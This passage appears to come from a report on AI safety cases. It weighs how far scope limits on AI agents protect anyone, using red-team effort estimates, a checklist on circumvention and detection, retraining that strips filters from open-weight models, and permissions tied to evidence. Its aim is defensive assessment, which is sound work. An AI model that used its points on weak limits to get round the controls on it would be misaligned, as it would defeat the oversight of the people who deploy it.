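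In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer does not release the assistant if the estimated risk is above a set threshold. After release, the red team keeps working, and the developer must respond before the risk crosses the threshold. Clymer and colleagues give the developer one month to respond, a figure they call arbitrary.

The method estimates how much effort it takes to get around a limit and who would make that effort, which is more useful than asking whether anyone can break it. Its weakest input is the estimate of how much effort people would be willing to make, which comes partly from experts' judgements. Clymer and colleagues also had in mind novices planning large-scale harm with less than $30,000. A user who exceeds an agent's scope is more likely to be a customer or employee with a valid account, a modest aim and the chance to experiment every day.

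Before a safety case counts a scope limit as protection, it should show:

1. which out-of-scope uses the limit is meant to prevent, and how much harm each could do
2. what share of that use, weighted by harm, the limit stops, since the share of users who obey it can mislead
3. how much effort a red team needed to defeat it, with members at least as skilled and motivated as the users the company expects
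4. how often people who defeat one layer also defeat the next
5. how quickly the company would detect a new method of circumvention, and whether it could respond before serious harm occurred
6. how often the limit blocks permitted work, because that gives users a motive to defeat it

A limit that runs only on the user's own computer will usually do badly on the third and fourth points, but the company can still count it as protection against accidents.

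Developers of open-weight models cannot meet the fifth requirement. Tse and colleagues note that a developer's fix for a flaw helps only the users who choose to install it. They conclude that developers should set stricter thresholds for dangerous capabilities before release. The safety case then has to show that the model would remain safe enough after any retraining an attacker could afford. Reversing known filters costs perhaps $100 of computing, so filtering alone cannot support that claim unless the data needed for the retraining is very hard to get.

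A safety case can also go out of date, for example when the company updates the model or connects a new tool. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes linking an agent's permissions to the evidence and assumptions behind them, so that the permissions change when the evidence does. A new version of the refund agent would then be unable to issue refunds until it passed its tests. Staff would find that the agent no longer does a task it handled the day before, so the company would need to give them another way to do it.
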